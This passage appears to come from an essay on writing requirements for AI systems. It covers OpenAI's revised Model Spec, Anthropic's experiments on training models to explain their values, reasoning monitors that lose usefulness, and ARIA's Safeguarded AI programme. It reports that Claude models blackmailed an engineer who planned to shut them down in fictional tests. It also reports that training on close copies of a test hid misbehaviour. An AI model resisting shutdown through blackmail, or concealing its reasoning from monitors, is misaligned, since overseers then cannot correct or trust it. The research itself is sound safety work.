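OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, explains this approach. As models take more consequential actions, they meet situations their instructions don't address, and they need to understand people's intentions and values to judge what to do. OpenAI dropped much of the Model Spec's detailed guidance on style and reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

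"Be considerate to staff" would fit easily into such a document. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), "care" includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following social and professional norms. But OpenAI doesn't leave everything to judgment. Harm minimisation includes firm safety boundaries as well as attention to foreseeable consequences, and a "chain of command" determines which instructions apply when they conflict. Like a rulebook's mathematical ranking, the chain sets priorities, but it is written in prose and a model still has to interpret it.

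The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the new version of its Model Spec, and that the company is exploring new ways to train them on its principles. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers most of the edits improvements but criticises many of the new examples. Several considerations in them point to the same answer, so they don't show what OpenAI wants when considerations conflict. This matters because the document relies on judgment, and its readers, including the model, have to work out from the examples how much weight each value carries.

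The best evidence for leaving a requirement in words is that a model can apply reasons to situations its training never covered. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models in fictional dilemmas where a model could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the training examples also explained its behaviour in terms of its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this material.

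They got the same improvement from a very different set of examples that was 1/28 the size. In each example, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, so the AI never had to resist temptation itself. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit than models trained on close copies of the test.

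Training a model on close copies of a test's scenarios can hide a problem from anyone who looks only at the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and it then almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

These experiments used fictional dilemmas and models that are now old. They also measured how often models misbehaved, and a 1% rate in cases designed to tempt a model may mean very little misbehaviour in ordinary use. But a low rate doesn't rule out a particular action, whereas blocking a tool call does.

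Seven months later, another team at Anthropic was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also saw training that didn't carry over, so someone writing a document for a model can't assume the model will apply its principles everywhere, however well they are written.

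Lindsey adds that checking a model by reading its reasoning is becoming harder. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Anthropic is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity. A program that checks for an approval before a file goes out doesn't have this problem, because it has to examine only what the assistant is trying to send and to whom.

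### How ARIA's programme changed

ARIA published the first plan for its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 and a very different one in May 2026.

Dalrymple's 2024 plan centred on a "gatekeeper", a safeguard that would let an autonomous AI act only within agreed specifications. Frontier models would help experts write the world model and the specification, search for proofs, and train a controller that is easy to verify. The plan aimed to refute three common doubts: that nobody can specify what safety means in the real world, that provably safe systems couldn't compete, and that nobody would use them.

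Dalrymple also hoped to change the incentives for countries and companies racing to build AI. Suppose they came to believe that verified systems could protect humanity against rogue AI within 15 years, while earning more than 5% of what unrestricted AI could earn. Under the plan's assumptions, it could then be rational for all of them to hold back together.

Ammann's 2026 plan gives two reasons for changing the programme. Frontier AI had improved faster than ARIA expected, so the agency cancelled the part that would have trained its own models and moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. A timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

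The plan starts with cybersecurity, where the terms are unusually easy to ground, but it still lists power grids, medical devices and robots among possible applications. Ammann doesn't say that anyone tried to specify real-world safety and failed. An earlier American programme, HACMS, put formally verified software into real vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board, and the verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers. The obstacle was the work of writing proofs, which grew steeply with the size of the system. AI can now do much of that work. The cancelled part was meant to show that provably safe systems could compete, so the applications will have to demonstrate that instead.

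Dickson expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models and specifications. Ammann's plan divides the work in a similar way. People audit the specifications, and trust then depends on those specifications. The plan funds tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and that help people put what they want into words. Reviewers will need these tools, because people in the grid games often approved specifications that allowed a loss.
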